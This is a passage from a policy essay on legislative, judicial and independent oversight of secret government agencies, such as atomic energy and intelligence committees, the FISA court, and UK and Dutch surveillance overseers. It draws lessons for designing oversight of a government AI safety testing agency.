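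Secrecy skews the complaints that legislators hear. A developer knows how the agency treated its model and can complain about delay and expense, but people whom a lax test would endanger do not know that they have anything to complain about. A committee that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly that the agency is too strict, which may push both the committee and the agency towards capture, meaning that they come to serve the companies they oversee. To learn where the agency is too lax, the committee has to examine the agency's work on its own initiative.

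### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had almost every power a patrolling committee could want. Congress created it in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. This account of the committee comes mainly from *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study by the Congressional Research Service.

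The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from one party. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, which sent the same text to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, committee members negotiated the final one. The committee employed about 20 people when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks. In 1954 Congress placed the same duty to inform on the Defense Department for its nuclear work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

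Members also saw some decisions before they took effect. From 1951 the AEC had to notify the committee and wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions, including some about what to classify, and could block them by resolution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without passing a law. A statute can still require an agency to give notice and wait, which gives legislators time to object.

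The committee's senators also used their power to confirm appointments. They confirmed John McCone as head of the AEC only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it. His predecessor, Lewis Strauss, had kept some information from the committee on the grounds that he was also a confidential adviser to the president. The members fought him over it, and in 1958 he declined another term.

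The committee mostly used this power to push the AEC to build faster. Its members believed in nuclear energy and defended the AEC's budget against other legislators. One member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency. Senator Stuart Symington joined in 1971 because the military had refused to tell his foreign relations subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas. He got the information, but he was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

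Other members of Congress were poorly placed to notice, since only the joint committee had the facts. It sent them a single bill, which they usually passed. Mokrosinska's remedy of adding opposition members would not have helped, because members of both parties wanted more reactors. Opposition members check an agency only on questions that divide the parties. By the 1970s nuclear safety was dividing the committee. After splitting up the AEC, Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and reassigned its functions.

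Reformers have proposed copying the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. When Senator Mike Mansfield suggested a similar committee for the CIA, a paper in the agency's files, *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, predicted "an almost unworkable situation", arguing that control of executive departments belonged to the executive. After the September 11 attacks, the 9/11 Commission recommended either a joint intelligence committee modeled on the atomic energy committee or committees that both authorized and funded the agencies. Congress did neither, as the Congressional Research Service (2012) reported, and several outside groups still considered intelligence oversight "dysfunctional".

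Yet Congress had already given the intelligence committees the joint committee's best-known power, the right to be kept "fully and currently informed", in the 1970s. The joint committee got more from that right because it also had an expert staff, members who badly wanted to shape the programme and no rival committee on the subject.

### The American intelligence committees

Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the CIA but mostly trusted it to regulate itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The press then reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, documented this and other abuses, including plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

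For especially sensitive covert operations, US law lets the president inform only eight legislators, who lead the two parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. Similarly, during the Second World War, four committee chairmen reviewed the funding for the atomic bomb, which the government hid in other agencies' budgets. President George W. Bush's administration also briefed only a handful of members about its warrantless wiretapping. In 2003 one of them, Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, told the vice president in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the programme, partly because he could not consult staff or lawyers, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. Such briefings let an administration claim that it informed Congress, even though the few members it briefs can do little.

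In 2010 Congress required the president to tell the other committee members when a restricted briefing has taken place and to describe its subject in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either give them the details or explain in writing why not.

A full committee with determined staff can do much more. The Senate committee's staff spent years reading millions of pages of CIA records on the detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In 2014 the committee published a long summary, which concluded that the CIA had misled its overseers. But the staff had to work in a building the CIA provided, on a computer network it ran. The CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's files.

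For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), Zegart interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and counted the hearings that 15 congressional committees held in five of the years from 1985 to 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, compared with 77 for the energy committee and 104 for foreign affairs. From 1985 to 2005 the Senate intelligence committee considered about six bills a year, compared with 161 for the banking committee.

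The counts measure a committee's activity rather than the quality of its oversight. A committee may have few bills because its subject needs few laws, and a phone call from a staff member may stop a bad plan without leaving any record. Zegart acknowledges most of this. Still, nearly everyone she interviewed thought oversight was poor and getting worse.

Her explanation is that good oversight does not help members win elections. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers vote, organize and supply free information. No state has a similar group of voters focused on intelligence, and members cannot tell voters what they have done. In 2009, only two of the 535 members of Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Members could read the classified material only in a secure room, and one staff member guessed that fewer than half of them did.

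Congress has also made it harder for members to learn on the job. The House limits most members of its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had a limit until 2005. Between 1975 and 2008, 15 per cent of the Senate intelligence committee's members served ten years or more, compared with 30 per cent on the armed services committee. The intelligence committee's staff shrank from 40 to 34 between 1977 and 2007, while the armed services committee's staff grew by 59 per cent.

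The other weakness is that the intelligence committees authorize programmes but the appropriations committees fund them, so officials who lose with one can quietly try the other. The Senate intelligence committee twice voted to cancel a satellite programme whose cost had reportedly risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators, who were also handling the entire defence budget, kept funding it. A proposal to give the intelligence committee power over appropriations failed in the Senate by 73 votes to 24, with all but one member of the appropriations committee opposed.

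Secrecy cannot be the only cause of weak oversight. The Senate's foreign relations and armed services committees have also held fewer hearings since the 1990s, according to War on the Rocks, even though outsiders can follow much more of their work. Zegart thinks that even if officials told Congress everything, members without expertise would not know what to ask.

How far her findings apply to a safety agency depends on who would suffer from its mistakes. People who live near a nuclear plant vote in the same district, so their representative has a reason to learn about reactors. A dangerous AI model could harm people everywhere, whereas the companies that build AI models are few, rich and well organized. Many people will be eager to inform the legislators who oversee AI testing, but most of them will be from the industry.

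Zegart wants the House to abolish its term limits, and she doubts the usual defence that they stop members from growing too close to the agencies. That danger appears to be real, because the joint committee had no term limits and its members became both expert and close to the AEC. A compromise would be to let members stay but rotate the chair, as the joint committee did from 1953, and to include some members who have no part in promoting the technology.

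### The British committee

The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) describes research that found wide variation in oversight of the armed forces, both among democracies with parliaments and among those with an American-style congress. The variation depended on the number and focus of the oversight committees, and on how much control the executive had over them. The research had started from the idea that the two types of legislature would oversee secrets differently, but abandoned it. A book from the same research covers more than a dozen countries. Vance (2026), in a book review, notes that parliaments struggle with capacity and motivation.

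Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee shows how the executive can control a committee that has real access. Parliament created it in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. Its nine members come from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. They can require the intelligence agencies to provide information, but a minister can refuse. The prime minister sees each report before Parliament does and can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. The committee must tell Parliament when passages have been removed, and it marks the gaps with asterisks so the public can see where they were.

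The British prime minister must clear reports by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee before they are published, and can therefore delay them. The committee gave Prime Minister Boris Johnson its report on the threat from Russia in October 2019. He cleared it only after the general election that December, and it could not be published until Parliament appointed a new committee in July 2020. That month the members elected Julian Lewis as chair over the government's preferred candidate, and the Conservative Party responded by expelling him from its parliamentary group for several months.

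Staffing has caused a longer dispute. The committee's staff belong to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and contains some of the bodies the committee oversees. In 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, said that it had too few people to do its job and blamed the Cabinet Office's control over its staff. He wanted them moved out of the department.

Some security work has also moved outside the committee's oversight. The 2013 act gives it oversight of the three main agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and a memorandum with the prime minister lists other bodies it oversees. But ministers gave policy departments tasks such as screening foreign takeovers and protecting telecoms networks. When the committee asked them to update the memorandum, they replied that each department's ordinary select committee could scrutinize the work. Those committees do not routinely see highly classified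 material. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, also belongs to a policy department, so its work could be affected by the same gap in oversight.

### Whether oversight weakens a democracy

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that sharing secrets with legislators makes a country safer, though officials sometimes argue the opposite. A government needs public support for its security policies, but citizens cannot tell whether a secret hides a sound plan or a blunder. They have more reason to trust the government if they know that the facts will come out later and that they can then punish bad leaders. Colaresi calls the institutions that make this possible retrospective oversight. They include freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with powers to investigate, and a free press.

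In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) tested the idea with a new dataset on these institutions in democracies. He used a Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank sports teams from their results. Each side in a contest has an ability score, and the chance that A beats B is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give each side a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives the stronger side about 62 per cent. Researchers can then estimate whether a feature, here oversight, raises a country's score.

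Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than those without it, and could expect to inflict more casualties on their enemies. They did best when they combined oversight with competitive elections. According to *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018), he also found in his book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that democracies with effective oversight spent more on their armed forces and had more public support for military action.

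These results count against the claim that oversight must cripple a security service, but they are weaker evidence that oversight causes success. Countries with a free press and a strong legislature may also be richer or better governed in ways that help them win. Countries that already feel safe may find it easier to open their files. Governments that expect scrutiny might also avoid disputes they would lose, which would be a benefit of oversight but would not make them better at fighting.

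The mechanism is uncertain too. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* noted that nobody had yet shown that democracies with more retrospective oversight can keep more secret in the meantime, and set out to test this with data on military mobilizations that governments carried out privately. Hernes, who once led Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, wrote in a review of the book that such committees rarely deal with foreign policy and mostly examine the surveillance of a country's own citizens. If so, they are unlikely to have helped win many international disputes, and the statistical link may reflect something else about the countries that have them.

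This research offers only limited reassurance to a safety agency, because it concerns winning disputes rather than preventing laboratory accidents. Colaresi's theory also depends on secrets eventually reaching the public, so it gives little support for a committee that reads everything and never publishes.

### Choices for a new agency

A legislature could give the job to its intelligence committee, which has clearances and secure rooms but little spare time, or to the committee that handles the technology, which knows the industry but may want to promote it. A cleared subcommittee of the technology committee, with some members from committees on public health or security, would probably do better than either. Its remit should cover a function, such as "government testing of frontier models", so that it still applies if ministers move the work to another agency. Other committees should also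 be allowed to see the secrets, because nobody could contradict the joint committee when it alone had access. Some of the subcommittee's members should also sit with the budget committee when it considers the agency's money. Up to three of the joint committee's senators had this right from 1951, but the House never granted it to the joint committee's representatives.

A smaller committee is more likely to keep secrets but less likely to stay honest. In 1945 the Senate chose 11 members rather than 18 for its first atomic energy committee, after Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued that a large committee would scatter responsibility and that the military would trust a small one more. Nine to 15 members seems reasonable, with the opposition holding nearly half the seats and able to demand documents without the majority's consent. In an emergency the agency could brief only the chair and the senior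 opposition member, provided it tells the other members the same day that the briefing took place and gives them the details within a week or two.

The legislature should employ the staff directly and own the computers they use. For an AI testing agency, at least a few of the staff should be able to read raw test results and notice when any are missing. Legislators have too little time to do this themselves, and a committee that relies on experts on loan from the agency will get the agency's view of its own work.

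Members also need to know what they may say in public. They should be free to reveal, without asking the agency, that it has refused a request or missed a deadline, how they voted, and whether they are satisfied with what they saw. Wyden's warning in 2011 shows that such statements may achieve little when the facts stay hidden, so the committee also needs a way to release the facts. The US Senate's rules let its intelligence committee vote to disclose a secret. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide.

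The House has a similar rule, and in 2018 the Republican majority on its intelligence committee used it to publish a memo accusing the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers. The Democrats' reply came out three weeks later. The rules could require the majority and the minority to publish their accounts on the same day, which would make it harder to use a secret for political advantage.

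## Independent boards, inspectors and judges

A legislator on a cleared committee has many other duties and may lose their seat at the next election. An unelected overseer can examine the secrets full time, stay for years and hire people who understand the technology. But voters cannot remove an unelected overseer, so the overseer's accountability depends heavily on who has the power to do so.

### Choices in designing an overseer

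An overseer can approve an agency's actions beforehand or review them afterwards. Prior approval can prevent irreversible harm, such as the release of a virus from a badly planned experiment, but the overseer sees only a plan, usually written by the people who want to carry it out. A later reviewer can compare the plan with what happened.

Legislators must also decide whether the overseer can stop an agency's action or only give advice that the agency can ignore. Congress chose a compromise for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The board can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one.

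Neither kind of power is much use without information. An overseer that has to ask for documents depends on the agency's goodwill, and even a legal right to them may need a court to enforce it. Like a legislative committee, the overseer needs its own experts. It also needs its own money, because an agency that controls the budget can weaken the overseer without refusing any documents. Finally, it needs a right to publish, because otherwise the agency can suppress an unwelcome finding by classifying it.

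Four arrangements for overseeing surveillance show how these choices work in practice. In the Netherlands, two committees divide the job.

| Overseer | When it acts | Force of its decisions | Where its information comes from | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** | Mostly afterwards | Advisory | A legal right to agencies' records, except those on covert action | Its own members and staff |
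| **US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court** | Beforehand | Binding | The government's application, and answers to the judge's questions | Outside experts whom the court can appoint |
| **UK judicial commissioners** | Beforehand, or within three working days if urgent | Binding | The warrant application, plus findings by inspectors in the same office | An advisory panel on technology |
| **Dutch TIB** | Beforehand | Binding | The minister's request, and answers to follow-up questions | A technical expert among its three members |
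| **Dutch CTIVD** | During and afterwards | Mostly advisory, but binding on complaints and, since 2024, on some operations | Direct access to the intelligence services' systems | Its own staff |

### What the American privacy board found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether US counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and other liberties. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the White House, with members who served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 one of them, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials had heavily edited the board's first report to Congress. Congress then made the board an independent agency with five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. No more than three members may belong to the same party. The new board had no full-time chair until May 2013, shortly before Edward Snowden's disclosures.

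Its best-known work concerns the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of phone records under Section 215. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. Officials had credited the NSA's surveillance with contributing to 54 counterterrorism successes. The board examined the classified evidence for the 12 that involved the phone records.

In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack. The board thought the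 FBI might have found him anyway.

Three of the five members concluded that the programme had no adequate basis in law and should end. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought it lawful. Brand also argued that counting foiled plots was the wrong measure, because the programme's value lay in letting officials check connections quickly after a future threat. Her objection is fair, since a safeguard can be worth having before it has been needed. But after seven years of searching, one would expect a useful tool to have produced some clear successes, and the board had seen the government's best candidates.

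The board could not order the NSA to stop. After the 2015 ban, the phone companies kept the records under a new system. With a court's approval, the NSA could obtain the records of a suspect and of people up to two steps away in a chain of calls. In 2018 the agency still collected more than 434 million records, including duplicates, under orders covering only 11 targets.

The board reviewed the new system in a report declassified in February 2020. The system had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to look into a person, but it took no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA had shut the system down in 2019 after technical problems caused the agency to receive records it had no right to collect.

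Neither report needed to reveal a target's name or a method that was still secret. A safety agency's overseer could similarly report how many dangerous flaws a testing programme found that developers had missed, what the programme cost and what anyone did about the results. These figures would make it harder for officials to defend the programme with general claims about danger, though they would not settle whether it was worthwhile.

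### The American surveillance court

Judges had been approving the phone-record programme for seven years before the board's report. They sat on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 after the spying scandals of that decade. The government must usually get approval from one of the court's judges before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The chief justice selects the court's 11 members from serving federal judges, for terms of up to seven years.

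The court normally hears only the government. Judges issue ordinary search warrants this way too, but a defendant can later challenge the evidence at trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never face trial or learn of the surveillance, so nobody contests the government's version of the facts or law. The phone-record programme shows what can go wrong. The court first approved it in 2006 and renewed its approval about every 90 days, but no judge wrote a full opinion explaining why the statute allowed it until August 2013, after Snowden had made the programme public.

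In 2015 Congress required the court to name at least five outside experts in subjects such as privacy and communications technology. A judge who faces a new or significant legal question must appoint one of them as an amicus curiae, a "friend of the court", or explain why that would be inappropriate. In 2024 Congress added a similar requirement for the court's yearly review of a large programme that targets foreigners abroad.

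An amicus can tell a judge that the government has misread a statute. But judges usually review ordinary applications without an amicus, and those applications may rest on a false factual claim rather than a novel legal argument. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give amici a larger role and more access to evidence, but the bill never became law.

The court also depends on the government to report its own violations. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing new phone records each day with an "alert list" of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard of suspicion. The judges had been approving the programme based on an inaccurate description from the government.

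### The British double lock

In Britain a minister still decides whether to allow the most intrusive surveillance, but since 2018 a judge has had to agree as well. Under this "double lock", set out in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the minister must find a warrant necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, then reviews the minister's conclusions before the warrant takes effect. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and it lapses if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

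Lawyers have argued about how much the commissioner decides. The act requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, under which British judges traditionally asked whether an official's decision was lawful and rational, not whether they would have made it themselves. Critics feared that judges would therefore approve anything that was not absurd. The commissioners responded in guidance published in 2018 that they would apply a more demanding test, proportionality, when a warrant interfered with fundamental rights. The minister remains the main decision-maker, however, and if a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider the application.

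The same office inspects the intelligence agencies afterwards. This mattered in 2019, when MI5, the domestic security service, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, about serious failures in how it stored and deleted data. MI5 staff had known of problems for years while applying for warrants on the basis that proper safeguards were in place. Fulford said he could not reconcile what MI5 had told the judicial commissioners with what it knew. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

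Like their American counterparts in 2009, the British judges had approved an inaccurate description. A judge who relies on written applications is unlikely to discover such an error alone. A safety agency that needs approval for risky work should therefore let inspectors visit the laboratory and tell the approving judge what they found.

### The two Dutch committees

The Netherlands separates approval from inspection. Since 2018 the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) has reviewed ministers' decisions to let the intelligence services hack computers, intercept communications or use certain other powers. At least two of its three members must have experience as judges. If the committee finds a minister's permission unlawful, the service cannot act on it. An older body, the Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten (CTIVD), then examines how the services use their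 powers. Voters narrowly rejected the law behind this system in an advisory referendum shortly before it took effect.

Separating approval from inspection spares inspectors from having to criticize their own earlier approvals, but it can also let disagreements and gaps develop between the two bodies. The services complained that prior approval was too rigid for operations against foreign hackers, who can move to a new server in minutes. By the time a service had permission to enter one machine, the target might have left it.

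A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 and lasts four years addresses that complaint. In investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, the services can follow a target to new devices without returning to the TIB each time. In exchange, the CTIVD monitors these operations as they happen and can order a service to stop and delete what it has collected. Ministers can now appeal against binding decisions by either committee to the country's highest administrative court.

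Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 because he thought the plans removed too much of the committee's ability to judge technical risks beforehand. His objection is strongest where the harm is immediate. The CTIVD can order the services to delete data, but it cannot undo damage they cause by breaking into a hospital's computer to reach a target. Stopping an operation midway works better when the harm grows slowly and somebody is watching closely enough to notice it.

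An AI testing agency might face a similar choice, because testers who probe a model for dangerous abilities cannot get a judge's approval before every question. An overseer could approve the limits of a test beforehand, such as which computers the model may access, and let a technical inspector stop the test if it exceeds them.

### Interpreting a low refusal rate

From 1979 to 2012 the American surveillance court approved about 33,900 applications and refused 11, or roughly one in 3,000. British judicial commissioners handle thousands of applications a year and refuse well under 1 per cent. The Dutch committee, the TIB, rejected about one request in 20 in its first year. These figures do not show that the Dutch committee was strict, the British commissioners lenient or the American judges a rubber stamp.

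An excellent judge and a nearly useless one can have the same refusal rate. If no refusals are mistaken, the rate is the share of applications that deserve refusal multiplied by the share of those that the judge catches. Suppose an agency submits 1,000 applications. If its lawyers prepare carefully, only five may be bad, and a judge who catches all five refuses 0.5 per cent. If its lawyers are careless, 100 may be bad, and a judge who catches only five of them also refuses 0.5 per cent.

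Defenders of the surveillance court say that government lawyers send drafts to its staff, learn what troubles the judge, and change or withdraw weak requests before the court records a refusal. In 2013 Judge Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, tested this by having staff count the changes, which earlier statistics had left out. Over three months, 24.4 per cent of applications underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions.

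Since 2015 the federal courts have published fuller figures, which include proposed applications that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would not approve them. In 2018 the court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as proposed, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 completely. About a quarter were therefore modified or refused. The rate of complete refusal was 2.3 per cent, many times the old rate, though an unknown part of the rise is due to the different counting method.

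Even these figures don't show how many bad applications the judges approved. To find out, somebody has to check approved applications against the evidence. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, did so after the FBI wiretapped Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications, but Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions in them, including facts that weakened the case against Page.

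Horowitz's staff then examined 29 applications from other cases. The FBI was supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every fact in an application, but it could not produce the file for four of them. Each of the other 25 contained apparent errors or claims its file did not support, about 20 on average. The Justice Department later judged very few of the errors important. The court's approvals therefore do not seem to have been mostly wrong, but its judges were relying on facts the FBI had not checked as carefully as it had promised.

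A new agency could build such audits into its design. Each year, an inspector could compare a random sample of approved applications with the original evidence and publish the error rate. With the chief judge's consent, the inspector could also secretly submit a few deliberately flawed applications and count how many the judges caught. This would directly measure how well judges detect flaws, which the refusal rate does not show.

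### Inspectors general

An inspector general, like the one who carried out that audit, works inside a government agency but investigates it independently. The CIA and the NRC each have one. American inspectors general can read their agency's records, demand documents from contractors and report serious problems to Congress, but they cannot order the agency to change. In a safety agency, an inspector general can check things that outsiders can't see, such as whether managers rewrote an unfavourable test result.

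The law protects inspectors general mainly through publicity. The president can remove those in the large departments, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without that notice. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the president could give notice and remove them again.

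Replacing an inspector general can change an office as much as leaving the post vacant. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that the president chose Cheryl Mason, a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, to become that department's inspector general. It also reports that inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than they averaged in the same months of 2020 to 2024. A long government shutdown during that half-year probably explains some of the drop. The figures also do not measure how important or honest the reports were, and a loyal inspector could publish as many as before while avoiding every subject that might embarrass the secretary.

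### The fight over the privacy board

In January 2025 the president also removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving only one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs a quorum of three members to act officially. Two of the removed members, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. Their complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, alleged that the removals served only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

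The case raises two separate questions: whether Congress protected the members from removal, and whether the Constitution allows it to. The board's statute does not mention removal. According to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025), LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress showed its intent by giving members fixed, staggered terms and deleting the words that let them serve at the president's "pleasure". The Justice Department replied that the law contained no clear protection and called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created one when it rewrote the statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

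In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled for the members. Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier presided over the surveillance court, held that Congress had implicitly protected the board's members from removal when it made the board independent, and he ordered the government to let them return. On 1 July the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order. It thought the government was likely to win because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. In October the court postponed the appeal until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

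### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The president dismissed her, although the statute let him remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of independent agencies.

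The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, who can control them only with the power to dismiss them. It found support for this in the first Congress's 1789 debates and in later practice. It held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing in court.

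Chief Justice John Roberts also gave a democratic argument, that officials whom the president can dismiss are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). The argument is serious because an independent commission can be captured by industry or be wrong, and voters cannot replace it. If a commission that no president controls approves an unsafe reactor, it is hard to say whom voters should blame.

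The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that people at the time disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the Court upheld the restriction on removing Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow. The administration lost because it had not let the governor argue her case before dismissing her.

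Another argument for insulation applies especially to secret work. Officials can answer to voters through the president only if voters can find out what the officials did. When an official's job is to check the president's agencies and the evidence is secret, a president who dismisses the official can also keep voters from learning why the dismissal mattered. Roberts's argument is therefore stronger for an agency that makes public decisions about companies than for a board that checks secret agencies.

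The ruling may partly reflect that distinction. The privacy board makes no rules for private parties and brings no cases against them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Roberts as accepting that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". LeBlanc and Felten can argue that their offices do not. They could still lose on the simpler ground that Congress never wrote protection from removal into the law.

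Their appeal was apparently undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to rule for them. Four days later a panel of the D.C. Circuit considered removals at two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). Walton's order remains suspended in the meantime. The Supreme Court has also shown little interest in helping members of other boards. The day after *Slaughter*, it declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

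The effect on safety agencies is clearer. The NRC licenses reactors and fines the companies that run them, so the president can now almost certainly dismiss its commissioners at will. Trump had already dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The US centre that tests AI models never had protection from dismissal at will, because it belongs to a department that takes direction from the White House.

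### Protections that survive

| Overseer | Who chooses its members | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| **US privacy board** | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president at will, unless the courts rule otherwise |
| **US surveillance court** | The chief justice, from serving federal judges | Congress, by impeaching them as federal judges |
| **UK judicial commissioners** | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges | The prime minister, but only if both Houses of Parliament agree or on grounds such as a serious criminal conviction |
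| **TIB and CTIVD** | The Dutch government, from candidates proposed by the lower house of parliament | The government, on grounds listed in the law |
| **US inspectors general in large departments** | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, who must give Congress notice and reasons |

The surveillance court's judges are the American overseers best protected from dismissal, because the Constitution guarantees the tenure of federal judges and *Slaughter* did not affect it. The British and Dutch protections also remain in force, but an ordinary law could change them. A government can also weaken overseers without dismissing them. British judicial commissioners serve renewable three-year terms, so one who wants another term has some reason to avoid offending the government. Their office gets its staff and money through the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants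 they review. The Dutch reform of 2024 took away some of the TIB's work but left its members in their posts.

Congress could move an overseer out of the executive branch. According to Democracy Docket, Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions. The GAO already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be removed by the president alone. Such a body can inspect, audit and publish, but it probably could not license a reactor or order a company to withdraw an AI model, because those are executive powers. It may also struggle to get information, as the GAO did with HHS, so a statute should give it a quick way to enforce its requests in court.

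Congress could also give the power to dismiss an official to someone other than the president. It did this for Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, whose director can be dismissed only with the approval of a separate seven-member board. On 10 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the arrangement in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, reasoning that the president controls the board and, through it, the director. Congress can use this arrangement only for "inferior officers", who answer to someone below the president, and *Slaughter* did not settle the law for them.

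The ruling may not last. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler pointed out that the president had emptied six of the board's seven seats. The board now has no quorum and cannot dismiss anyone, so in practice the president cannot replace the director unless the Senate confirms new members. Adler doubts that controlling a board that cannot act gives the president real control, and he expects the administration to seek further review.

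The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set a quorum, a minimum number of members needed for a commission to act, which would stop a president from using a nearly empty commission to impose new rules. But the same rule gives a president more power over an overseer. If the privacy board cannot issue an official report without three members, a president can silence it by dismissing enough members. A statute could require a quorum for decisions that restrict people or companies, while letting a single remaining member demand documents, supervise staff and report to Congress. It could also require the staff to send unfinished reports to the cleared committees within a few days of any dismissal.

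## Reporting to the public without revealing the secrets

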